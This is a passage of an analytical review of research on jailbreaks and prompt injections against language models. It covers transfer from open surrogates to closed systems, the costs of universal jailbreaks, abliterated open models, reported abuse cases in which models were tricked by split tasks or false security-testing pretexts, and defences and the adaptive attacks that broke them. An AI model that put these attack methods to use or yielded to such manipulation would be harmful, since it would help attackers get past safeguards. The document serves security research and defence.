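The surrogate's resistance to attack may matter more. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3 VL were easy to attack, but gpt-oss-120B refused all the plain requests, and attacks found on three weaker open models worked on it only 2% to 24% of the time. If the competition's reasoning is right, attacks that beat gpt-oss-120B should transfer well. OpenAI also developed GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, so the three models may share some safety training. That could explain the high rates on OpenAI's models but not the 70% on Gemini 3 Flash. The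 2023 result on PaLM-2 was hard to explain for the same reason.

In three of the four studies, a Claude model had the lowest attack success rate of all the targets. In the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two GPT-5 models were all under 2%. Claude 2 also had the lowest rate in 2023. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates to how Anthropic trains its models, but Wu and colleagues list filters, model size and training as possible causes that their experiment can't separate.

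The studies didn't use surrogates from the Qwen versions that Anthropic says were trained on Claude's answers, so they don't show whether such a surrogate would do better. Wu and colleagues tested one of those versions, Qwen 3.5, but only as a target.

None of the four studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have announced since. Newer models aren't consistently harder to attack. When the competition's organisers replayed their attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, but 344 of those attacks had been chosen because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put it at a disadvantage. In the study by Wu and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often on the newer model, at 47.5% compared with 36.2%.

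### Filters that a surrogate doesn't have

Safeguard classifiers protect many closed products, but attackers who search for attacks on a surrogate model normally don't include these classifiers in the search. None of the four studies measured how much the classifiers reduce transfer. The competition's organisers asked vendors that used them by default to turn them off, so the competition's rates apply only to the models themselves. In the jailbreak studies, the companies' default filters may have been on, but the researchers couldn't tell a filtered answer from a refusal by the model.

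A filter is likely to block many transferred attacks, because a search on a surrogate selects for text that gets past the surrogate's own refusals, not for text that a separate filter would classify as harmless. If the model and the filter fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so an attack that works on the model 70% of the time and gets past the filter 10% of the time would succeed only 7% of the time.

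But the model and the filter may not fail independently. A filter might catch nearly all gibberish strings, because they are so unlike normal text. Readable jailbreaks could be harder to catch, since wording that hides the purpose of a request from the model may also hide it from the filter. Such wording helps less against a filter that reads the model's answer, because the answer has to contain the harmful material to be useful to the attacker. In an injection, though, the answer may look innocent, and the harm is in what the agent does. Hofer and colleagues point out that a filter could look for the commanding language that worked on Qwen3-4B, but the injections that worked on GPT-5 blend into the data around them.

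An attacker could also include a filter in the search, using an open-weight classifier as a stand-in for the company's own. The attack would then have to transfer to both the company's model and its filter. Papernot and colleagues' earlier attacks got past defences that their substitute model lacked, but that result is weak evidence here because those defences changed the target classifier itself rather than adding a separate filter.

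A vendor could measure the effect of its filters by running the competition's 2,679 attacks on the same model with the filters on and then off. Outsiders can't do this on their own because they don't control the filters. But Dziemian and colleagues gave their full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so either institute could run the test with a vendor's help.

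## What attackers can do, and are seen to do, without transfer

A transferred attack adds risk only to the extent that it gives attackers something they couldn't otherwise get, or lets them get it more cheaply, faster or with less risk of detection. Policy writers call this added risk "marginal risk". A jailbreaker without a transferred attack can still attack the closed system directly, or use an open model that has had its refusals removed. Transfer adds less risk when these alternatives work well.

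An alternative to transfer matters only if the attacker can use it. A novice could not carry out a search that takes a specialist six hours, but could paste in a finished attack. This advantage isn't unique to transfer, since anyone who finds a universal jailbreak by querying a closed system can share it too.

### Attacking the closed system directly

Researchers showed early on that attackers could succeed without a model's weights. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase and colleagues used a search like GCG's that also queried the target model, and got GPT-3.5 to output harmful strings that transferred attacks had failed to elicit. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion adapted simple attacks to each model's interface and reported a 100% success rate, as scored by a judge model, on GPT-3.5,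 GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time.

Closed systems have become harder to break since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations, according to Computer Weekly's account of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who test systems by attacking them), said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, since scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

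AISI has also beaten some of the strongest filters. In February 2026, it reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and against the classifier that screens inputs to GPT-5. The jailbreaks worked on harmful biology questions that the search had not used. Three months later, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

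The most systematic comparison comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and combined these into new jailbreaks, 1,000 at random and 500 put together by an experienced tester. They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The table shows the results for the newest model they tested from each company in July 2026.

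| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figures are what an attacker who already had FAR.AI's toolkit would spend, so they leave out the work of building it. For the two models without a universal jailbreak, the figure is a statistical lower bound. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries is good evidence that universal jailbreaks make up less than about 0.3% of all possible combinations. But the 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist, and an attacker might find one by searching more cleverly.

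The counts are probably too low, because the automated judges were strict. When people checked 600 of the answers, they found that the judges had passed only 2.3% of the failures but had missed 23.6% of the successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 0.764 × 95% + 0.023 × 5%, or 73%, just short of the 75% threshold. In biology, the judges missed 33% of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average. The misses must have been somewhat uneven, since the researchers did find ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. But because the judges missed so many successes, finding none on its successor, Grok 4.5, is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

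The zeros for Claude and GPT also apply only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt their input to the target's answers, because running them for every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered such methods, using 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

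Other findings show that the models without a universal jailbreak are not secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also says that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber requests. If the ChatGPT that AISI's testers broke in about six hours ran on GPT-5.5, as the date suggests, FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations missed a weakness that a skilled team could find within a working day.

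### Whether these findings depended on open weights

FAR.AI's researchers built their attacks without running a search on open weights. They combined building blocks from papers, code repositories and online forums with a few of their own, and sent the combinations to the closed models through the companies' ordinary interfaces. They expected exact copies of widely shared jailbreaks to work less well because companies patch them, so they mostly reused the idea behind a jailbreak in a new form. Some of those ideas may have come from experiments on open models, but nobody can trace the origin of most forum posts.

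Open models did help with the rest of the work. The researchers had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, write most of the harmful requests and the scoring guides. They used other open-weight models to rate the first set of requests, because closed models frequently refused. They did not try to break a closed model for either task.

The AISI search against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers is a less certain case. Timm and colleagues list it among the methods that search against a live target, so the search itself needed no surrogate. AISI's researchers may still have developed or tuned the method on models they could inspect. The people behind the GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak may have done the same.

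### What transfer saves a direct attacker

The FAR.AI prices put a rough ceiling on what a transferred attack is worth to someone who would otherwise search directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker who wants cyber help from Grok 4.5 can expect to find a universal jailbreak for about $24. A ready-made transferred attack would save him that money and some effort. Against Claude Fable 5, it would save him more than $14,000 if his only other option was the FAR.AI toolkit. Transfer is therefore worth most against the best-defended models, but it also seems to work worst on them, since attacks developed on open models usually did badly in the transfer tests on earlier Claude models.

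These figures don't account for the risk of detection, which an attacker avoids by searching on an open model. AISI's testers share their findings with the companies, so they probably don't have to worry about losing their accounts. An anonymous attacker does, so a direct search may take them much longer than six hours. Even so, Hofer and colleagues got better results on GPT-5 by searching directly than by transferring strings from small open models, and FAR.AI's fixed combinations don't need a long exchange with the target.

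Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data through the API, without releasing the weights. *Illusory Safety* (2025), another FAR.AI study, reported that such fine-tuning could undo the safeguards of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, much as it does with open models. The attacker then has a closed model that complies with harmful requests without a jailbreak. This works only on models that the company offers for fine-tuning, and the company can screen the training data.

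### Using an open model instead

An attacker who only wants a harmful answer can download an open-weight model and remove its tendency to refuse, a process often called abliteration, instead of attacking a closed system. He can also download a model that someone else has already modified. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many of these are probably copies of the same models in different sizes and formats. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

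Open models are often easy to jailbreak even with their safeguards in place. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's own API. The model refused every harmful request made directly. They then tried three attacks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, and each succeeded on 99.6% to 100% of requests overall. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, as Souly and colleagues found, but here the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

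The quickest of the three was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request. This is also transfer, between two generations of one developer's models, and it needed no gradients or search. The developer can block such a prompt in its own API, but nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI found the same pattern in November 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested Moonshot's latest open-weight model. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used one short piece of text, the same for every request. The figures are not quite comparable, because 99.4% is the highest result and 0.3% is the ordinary rate for direct requests, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. A developer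 that reported only the 0.3% would badly mislead readers about how the model behaves under attack.

For many harmful purposes, an attacker can already use an open model that complies almost every time, costs little and does not report its use to anyone. A transferred attack on Claude or GPT would take more trouble and carry more risk, so it helps only if the closed model gives a better answer.

### How far open models lag behind

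Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, and both came out in April. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for these two scores overlap.

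The lag seems longer in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 needed no jailbreak. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and assisted with offensive operations without objecting.

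Moonshot has since tried to limit what its open models can do, which is harder to reverse than training them to refuse. It removed much of the hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained without these precautions scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If developers of open models keep to such a policy, closed systems will keep their lead in hacking for longer, and attackers will gain more from attacking them.

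Transfer therefore matters most for capabilities that only closed systems have. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards today can download a model with similar abilities within that time. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. A successful transferred attack shortens that time. New closed models keep appearing, so there are always exclusive capabilities for such an attack to reach.

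But the attacker has to develop the attack on a surrogate that is months behind the target. This capability gap may itself reduce transfer, since an attack that fools a weaker model may not fool a stronger one. The competition results on Claude Opus 4.5 fit this, though stronger safety training explains them equally well.

Weakly defended closed models further narrow the cases in which an attacker benefits from transfer, because a transferred attack adds most when it reaches something that neither an open model nor a poorly protected closed model can provide. In Epoch's May figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, well above the best open model and within 3 points of the best closed one. FAR.AI put the price of a universal jailbreak for it at $278. An attacker who needed slightly more than an open model could offer could therefore have used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of breaking the strongest closed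 system.

Prompt injection is an exception to much of this. Someone who wants a company's email assistant to forward confidential messages can't use an open model instead, because he needs the access that the company's assistant has. If he can buy an account for the same product, he can still develop injections by testing them on it directly. If the company built the assistant for internal use, he can't, and a transferred attack may be the only kind he can prepare in advance. The low transfer rates in the tests on GPT-5 and Claude matter more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because the attacker has fewer ways around them.

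### What developers report about real abusers

Developers of closed systems publish accounts of some of the misuse they discover, and the methods in the best-known cases of 2025 were simple. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that state-backed hackers had tried to get past Gemini's safeguards, mostly with basic measures or public jailbreak prompts, and had failed. Around the same time, Microsoft sued a group for using customers' stolen credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and reselling that access.

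In October 2025, OpenAI said its models had refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking criminals, who then asked for pieces of code that looked harmless on their own. The next month, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing.

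None of these four accounts describes an input that someone optimised on an open model. The abusers lied about their purpose, divided up the work, copied public prompts or stole someone else's access. These methods need no technical knowledge of language models, and it is hard to train a model to resist the first two because security professionals make the same requests for good reasons.

Later reports of misuse are more alarming but often give few details about method. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", but does not explain how the users got Claude to help. Timm and colleagues cite lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations. Some of these people may not have used a jailbreak, because a request for ordinary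 information can serve a violent plan without looking harmful.

Case reports are also a biased sample, since developers can report only what they detect. Suppose that 10% of abusers use transferred attacks and the other 90% use cruder methods. If the developer catches 50% of those using cruder methods, who try many things and leave long records, but only 5% of those using transferred attacks, who succeed with a message or two, then transferred attacks make up about 1% of the cases it catches (0.5 of every 45.5). A report of 50 cases would quite likely include none. These detection rates are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and the companies can't know how many abusers they miss.

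A developer that catches a transferred attack may not recognise it as one, because the text of a readable jailbreak doesn't show whether its author wrote it by hand, found it by querying the closed model or developed it on an open-weight model such as Qwen. Suffixes of meaningless characters are easier to spot, so their absence from published cases is better evidence that abusers rarely use them. But an automatic filter may block these suffixes before any investigator looks at the account, which would also keep them out of published cases.

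The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic has criticised the release of powerful open-weight models, so it would have some reason to publicise an attack on Claude developed on one. Google and OpenAI release open-weight models themselves and might be less eager to publicise such attacks. The absence of these cases from Anthropic's reports is therefore slightly stronger evidence than their absence from Google's or OpenAI's.

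Even a complete collection of reports from closed developers would cover only the abuse of closed systems, and wouldn't show how many people had found it easier to switch to open models. Someone who runs an abliterated model on his own hardware has no provider to log his requests or ban him. Investigators may learn of the misuse afterwards from a seized computer or from malware that contains a model's output, but they have no continuous record like the one a closed developer keeps.

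## Defences built and tested on open weights

Public weights help defenders as well as attackers. Making a model itself harder to break usually requires changing its training, reading its internal states or computing its gradients, which university researchers can do with Llama or Qwen but not with Claude or GPT. Since 2023, they have used open models to develop filters, training methods and ways of intervening in a model's processing. Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their original tests, but those tests mostly used fixed sets of old attacks or a standard search, such as GCG, that did not account for the defence. An adaptive attack, designed to beat a particular defence, is a harder test.

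### Filters for improbable text

The suffixes from 2023 are mostly gibberish, which a language model predicts badly. A perplexity filter uses this to spot them. It runs a language model over the prompt and calculates

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If every token had a probability of 0.0001, it is 10,000. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold.

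A long prompt can mask the high perplexity of a short suffix. If 180 tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and 20 suffix tokens each have a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20. A windowed filter measures short stretches of the prompt separately, so it would still find the suffix, which has a perplexity of 10,000.

Attackers can also search for suffixes that look more natural. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that the standard GCG search had trouble finding suffixes that both worked and had low perplexity. But attackers with access to the weights who added low perplexity to the goals of the search almost always got past the simple filter, though they got past the windowed filter less reliably. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that a perplexity filter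 perfectly separated ordinary GCG suffixes from natural prompts on three open models. Adaptive suffixes, however, had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

Perplexity filters also block harmless prompts, because code, web addresses and mathematics can look improbable too. In a comparison in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026), a perplexity filter passed 88% of harmless prompts, while the other safeguards passed about 98%.

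The filter does better against the kind of attack that Zou and colleagues used. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) optimised gibberish injections on the open model Gemma 2 and sent them to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The filter caught 90% of them while flagging about 0.6% of harmless emails. It caught 68% of the injections optimised on Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It was nearly useless against readable attacks. On Gemini 2.0, at the same 1% false alarm rate, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

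SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, exploits a different weakness of gibberish suffixes, which often stop working if a few characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's answers. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, reports that this cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. Readable attacks are less fragile. Shi and colleagues had another model paraphrase the text containing the injections, which should also break a fragile string, but the attacks became only slightly less successful.

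### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers add attacks to a model's training data, along with the responses the model should give. Researchers had already tried this with image classifiers and found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Creating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training worked, but protected only against the kinds of attack used.

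Generating new attacks on language models takes a lot of compute. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a standard GCG search takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. Researchers have looked for substitutes that need less compute. One method from 2024 attacks the numbers that represent the tokens, much as soft prompts do, because these numbers can be changed smoothly. According to Shi and colleagues, the resulting robustness could carry over to attacks through ordinary text.

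Many defences still train on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how well these defences resist attacks. For each defence, they chose one of several general attack methods and tuned it. One method uses a language model to propose attacks, scores the results and retrains the model on the scores. Another has a language model mutate the most promising attacks over many generations. Neither method needs gradients from the target.

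StruQ trains a model to keep a user's instructions separate from the data it reads. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on it succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating messages from the system's operator. Meta SecAlign trains a model to resist prompt injection. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo test suite succeeded against it 2% of the time, but an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time.

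In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents such as Claude Code designed new attack algorithms on open models. These attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. They succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Andy Zou, who led the GCG study, and colleagues published a defence that targets the model's internal states rather than the wording of the prompt. They reasoned that every jailbreak has to end in a harmful answer, so a defence that disrupts harmful answers should work whatever method the attacker uses.

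The training penalises the model when its internal states on examples of harmful text resemble those of the original model, so a model that begins a harmful answer should become incoherent and produce something useless. A second penalty keeps the states on harmless text close to the original ones, so that the model stays useful.

Nasr and colleagues got past circuit breakers on 100% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, using the method that retrains an attacking model. They class the defence with StruQ and SecAlign because all three train a model on examples prepared in advance. Circuit breakers might fail as other adversarial training does, if an unfamiliar framing of a request leads to a harmful answer through internal states that the training examples didn't cover. Nasr and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

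A 100% success rate does not mean that every attempt worked. The researchers allowed themselves a large computing budget, and state that they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defence that made attacks require a hundred times more computation could score the same as one that did nothing. The added difficulty matters for closed systems, where attackers pay for queries and risk losing their accounts.

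### Secrecy and feedback

The same study broke nine other defences. They protect different kinds of system and the researchers tested them in different ways, so the rates below don't show which defence is strongest.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Mark outside text as untrusted; repeat the user's request after it | over 95% each |
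| RPO | Adds a protective text to the prompt, found by a gradient search | 98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers that look for attacks | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Another classifier of this type | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice, the second time without the user's request, and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

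RPO uses gradients to find text that makes a model refuse, whereas GCG uses them to find text that makes it comply. The protective text worked on the attacks it was optimised against, but Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without such prompts.

The MELON result is some evidence that companies benefit from keeping their defences private. Attackers' success rate was 19 percentage points higher when they knew the design, but it was still three in four when they knew nothing about it.

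The tests may exaggerate the threat to some closed products. The automated attack on the classifiers received their confidence scores after each attempt, which a commercial system might not reveal. But the study also included a competition in which more than 500 people, given only limited feedback, beat every defence they faced. On a shared subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

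Most of the attacks in the study were readable text, and most needed only the target's responses. Access to weights let academics build and test these defences, but attackers didn't need gradients to beat them.

### How a suffix takes over the model's reply

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, June 2025) is the best example of the two uses of open-model research. It is a study of why GCG suffixes work and why some are so much more universal than others, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2. The researchers made 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

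The software that runs a chat model adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the message ends and the reply should begin. The model produces the first word of its reply from its internal state at the last of these tokens. Information can move from one token to another only through the model's attention, which weighs how much each earlier token contributes to the current one.

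Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the marker tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and almost all of them then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the first words of the reply had a much smaller effect. To test whether the suffix merely supplied the agreeable opening that GCG aims for, they wrote that opening into the reply themselves. With most suffixes, blocking attention to the marker tokens still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

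In the reverse test, the researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request, and copied what the attention had delivered to the marker tokens in each successful attack into the failed one. In most cases the model then gave a harmful answer. The route from the suffix to the marker tokens is therefore necessary for these attacks and mostly sufficient.

They then measured how strongly the suffix controls that route. At each layer, attention adds a list of numbers to the state at the last marker token. This total, t, is the sum of the contributions from all parts of the prompt, and the dominance of a part with contribution c is

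D = (c·t) / (t·t)

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. For example, suppose the lists have only two numbers. If the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the harmful request contributes (0, 1), the total is (3, 4), so the suffix has a dominance of (9 + 12)/25 = 0.84 and the request has 0.16.

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. The contribution of the harmful request itself almost disappeared, which fits the single example Lin and colleagues had examined. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that more universal suffixes dominated more strongly, but the correlation in the most informative layer was 0.55, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

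The researchers changed the GCG attack's search to reward suffixes that attract attention from the marker tokens. The new search took no more compute than the old one. Each search used a single request, and the table shows the average share of harmful requests on which the resulting suffixes worked.

| Model | Standard GCG | GCG with the added goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 20.9% |
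| Llama 3.1 | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The study's claimed "up to ×5" gain in suffix universality comes from Llama 3.1, where the increase was about 4.5-fold from a very low starting point. On Qwen 2.5, which was already easy to attack, the search increased universality by only about a tenth.

**Use in defence.** For each prompt, the defence finds the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the marker tokens, and cuts their strength to a tenth. It needs no retraining and no advance knowledge of which part of the prompt is a suffix. On 1,500 jailbreak prompts chosen so that about 60% worked, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. (Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the reduction in attack success as between 2.5-fold and 10-fold, but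 these figures give at most 6.4-fold.)

The attack result is limited evidence of a risk to closed systems, because the experiment measured success on more requests to the same model, not transfer to other models. Dominating Gemma 2's attention may depend on details that other models don't share, as Lin and colleagues' example from Llama-2-Chat suggested.

The defence is useful mainly to developers of closed systems, because they control how their models run. Someone who has downloaded an open model can leave it out. But the reported success rates come from suffixes made on unprotected models. An attacker could run the search with the defence in place, and results from other defences suggest that this would restore at least part of the attack's success. The defence also depends on suffixes having unusually high dominance. The handwritten jailbreak had much lower dominance, so the defence may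 do little against the readable attacks that have worked best on recent closed systems.

### Screening prompts with small models

Cai and colleagues used transfer as a defence in May 2026. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a tiny one, a developer can try each prompt on the tiny model first and see how it responds.

The researchers made 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open models and sent them to six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters each. The jailbreaks often produced unsafe answers from the small models, while harmless prompts almost never did.

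The proposed safeguard works in three steps.

1. A small draft model writes 20 answers to the user's prompt.
2. A safety classifier reads each answer together with the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe. A refusal from the draft model also counts as a warning sign.
3. If more than 15% of the answers are unsafe, the system refuses. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model.

With 20 drafts, the system blocks a prompt only if at least four are unsafe. If the drafts were independent, a jailbreak that gave each draft a 30% chance of being unsafe would get through about 11% of the time. That figure would rise to about 41% if the chance were 20%, and to about 87% if it were 10%. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless prompts.

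In the tests, the safeguard let through fewer attacks than the same classifier reading only the prompt. The average reduction was 57% for GCG attacks but only about 8% for AutoDAN, a method that writes readable jailbreaks. The safeguard also beat the classifier reading the large model's actual answer by an average of 17%, but this advantage varied widely and was consistent only when the target was Llama 3. The main gain was speed. Checking a prompt took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a large model's complete answer took up to 334 seconds. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

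The proposal is designed around attacks transferring from strong models to weak ones, the direction that worked best in the public competition on prompt injection. The safeguard may depend less on transfer than this design suggests, because one of the two draft models in the main tests, OPT-125M, is a plain next-token predictor without safety training. It may give unsafe answers to harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Testing the same requests without the jailbreaks would show how much the jailbreaks contribute to its unsafe answers.

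An attacker needs a prompt that makes the large model give a harmful answer while the draft model gives a harmless one. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models split text into tokens differently. This is a weak barrier because the finished attack is ordinary text and the attacker can download the same draft model to test it. A disguised request might also pass if it is too complicated for the 125-million-parameter draft model, which would answer with harmless nonsense. Cai and colleagues tested the safeguard only with open target models, so its value for a system like ChatGPT is unknown.

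### From the laboratory to closed products

Google's tests on Gemini 2.0 are the best-documented case of a closed developer testing published defences on its own model. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against injections designed to make the model send a user's private data to an attacker. Without any defence, at least one automated attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario, and a very successful attack could cost less than $10 to create.

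Shi and colleagues compared attacks transferred from the undefended model with adaptive attacks made on the defended one. The adaptive attack did as well or better in 16 of 24 comparisons. The transferred attack did better in the other eight, probably because the defence gave the adaptive attack's search confusing feedback without making the model much safer. They therefore recommend testing a defence with both kinds of attack.

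Google then adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The team generated thousands of successful injections with its own automated attacks, wrote safe responses to them and trained the model on the pairs. The table shows the percentage success rate of new attacks designed for each model. TAP and actor-critic produce readable text, while beam search produces mostly gibberish.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
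| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 53%. The training nearly eliminated gibberish attacks and had the least effect on the best readable attack. Its effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the two models.

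A set of 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. The low transfer rates that other researchers have measured on GPT-5 and Claude may also overstate those models' robustness.

The work on Gemini 2.5 drew on published research, but its link to open models is only partly clear. To write the safe responses, the team used a published defence that places a warning after the untrusted text, which requires no access to weights. The report cites adversarial training on open models as related work but does not claim to have adopted those methods, and the general idea of adversarial training is older than chatbots. The team did use an open model, Gemma 2, to test a defence that monitors attention, because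 this was cheaper than testing it on Gemini.

One of the strongest defences in Google's tests uses a separate model to check whether an agent's action makes sense given the user's request, without showing that model the outside text that might contain an injection. Shi and colleagues note that the defence resembles AlignmentCheck, part of an open-source safety toolkit from Meta, but that the two teams worked in parallel.

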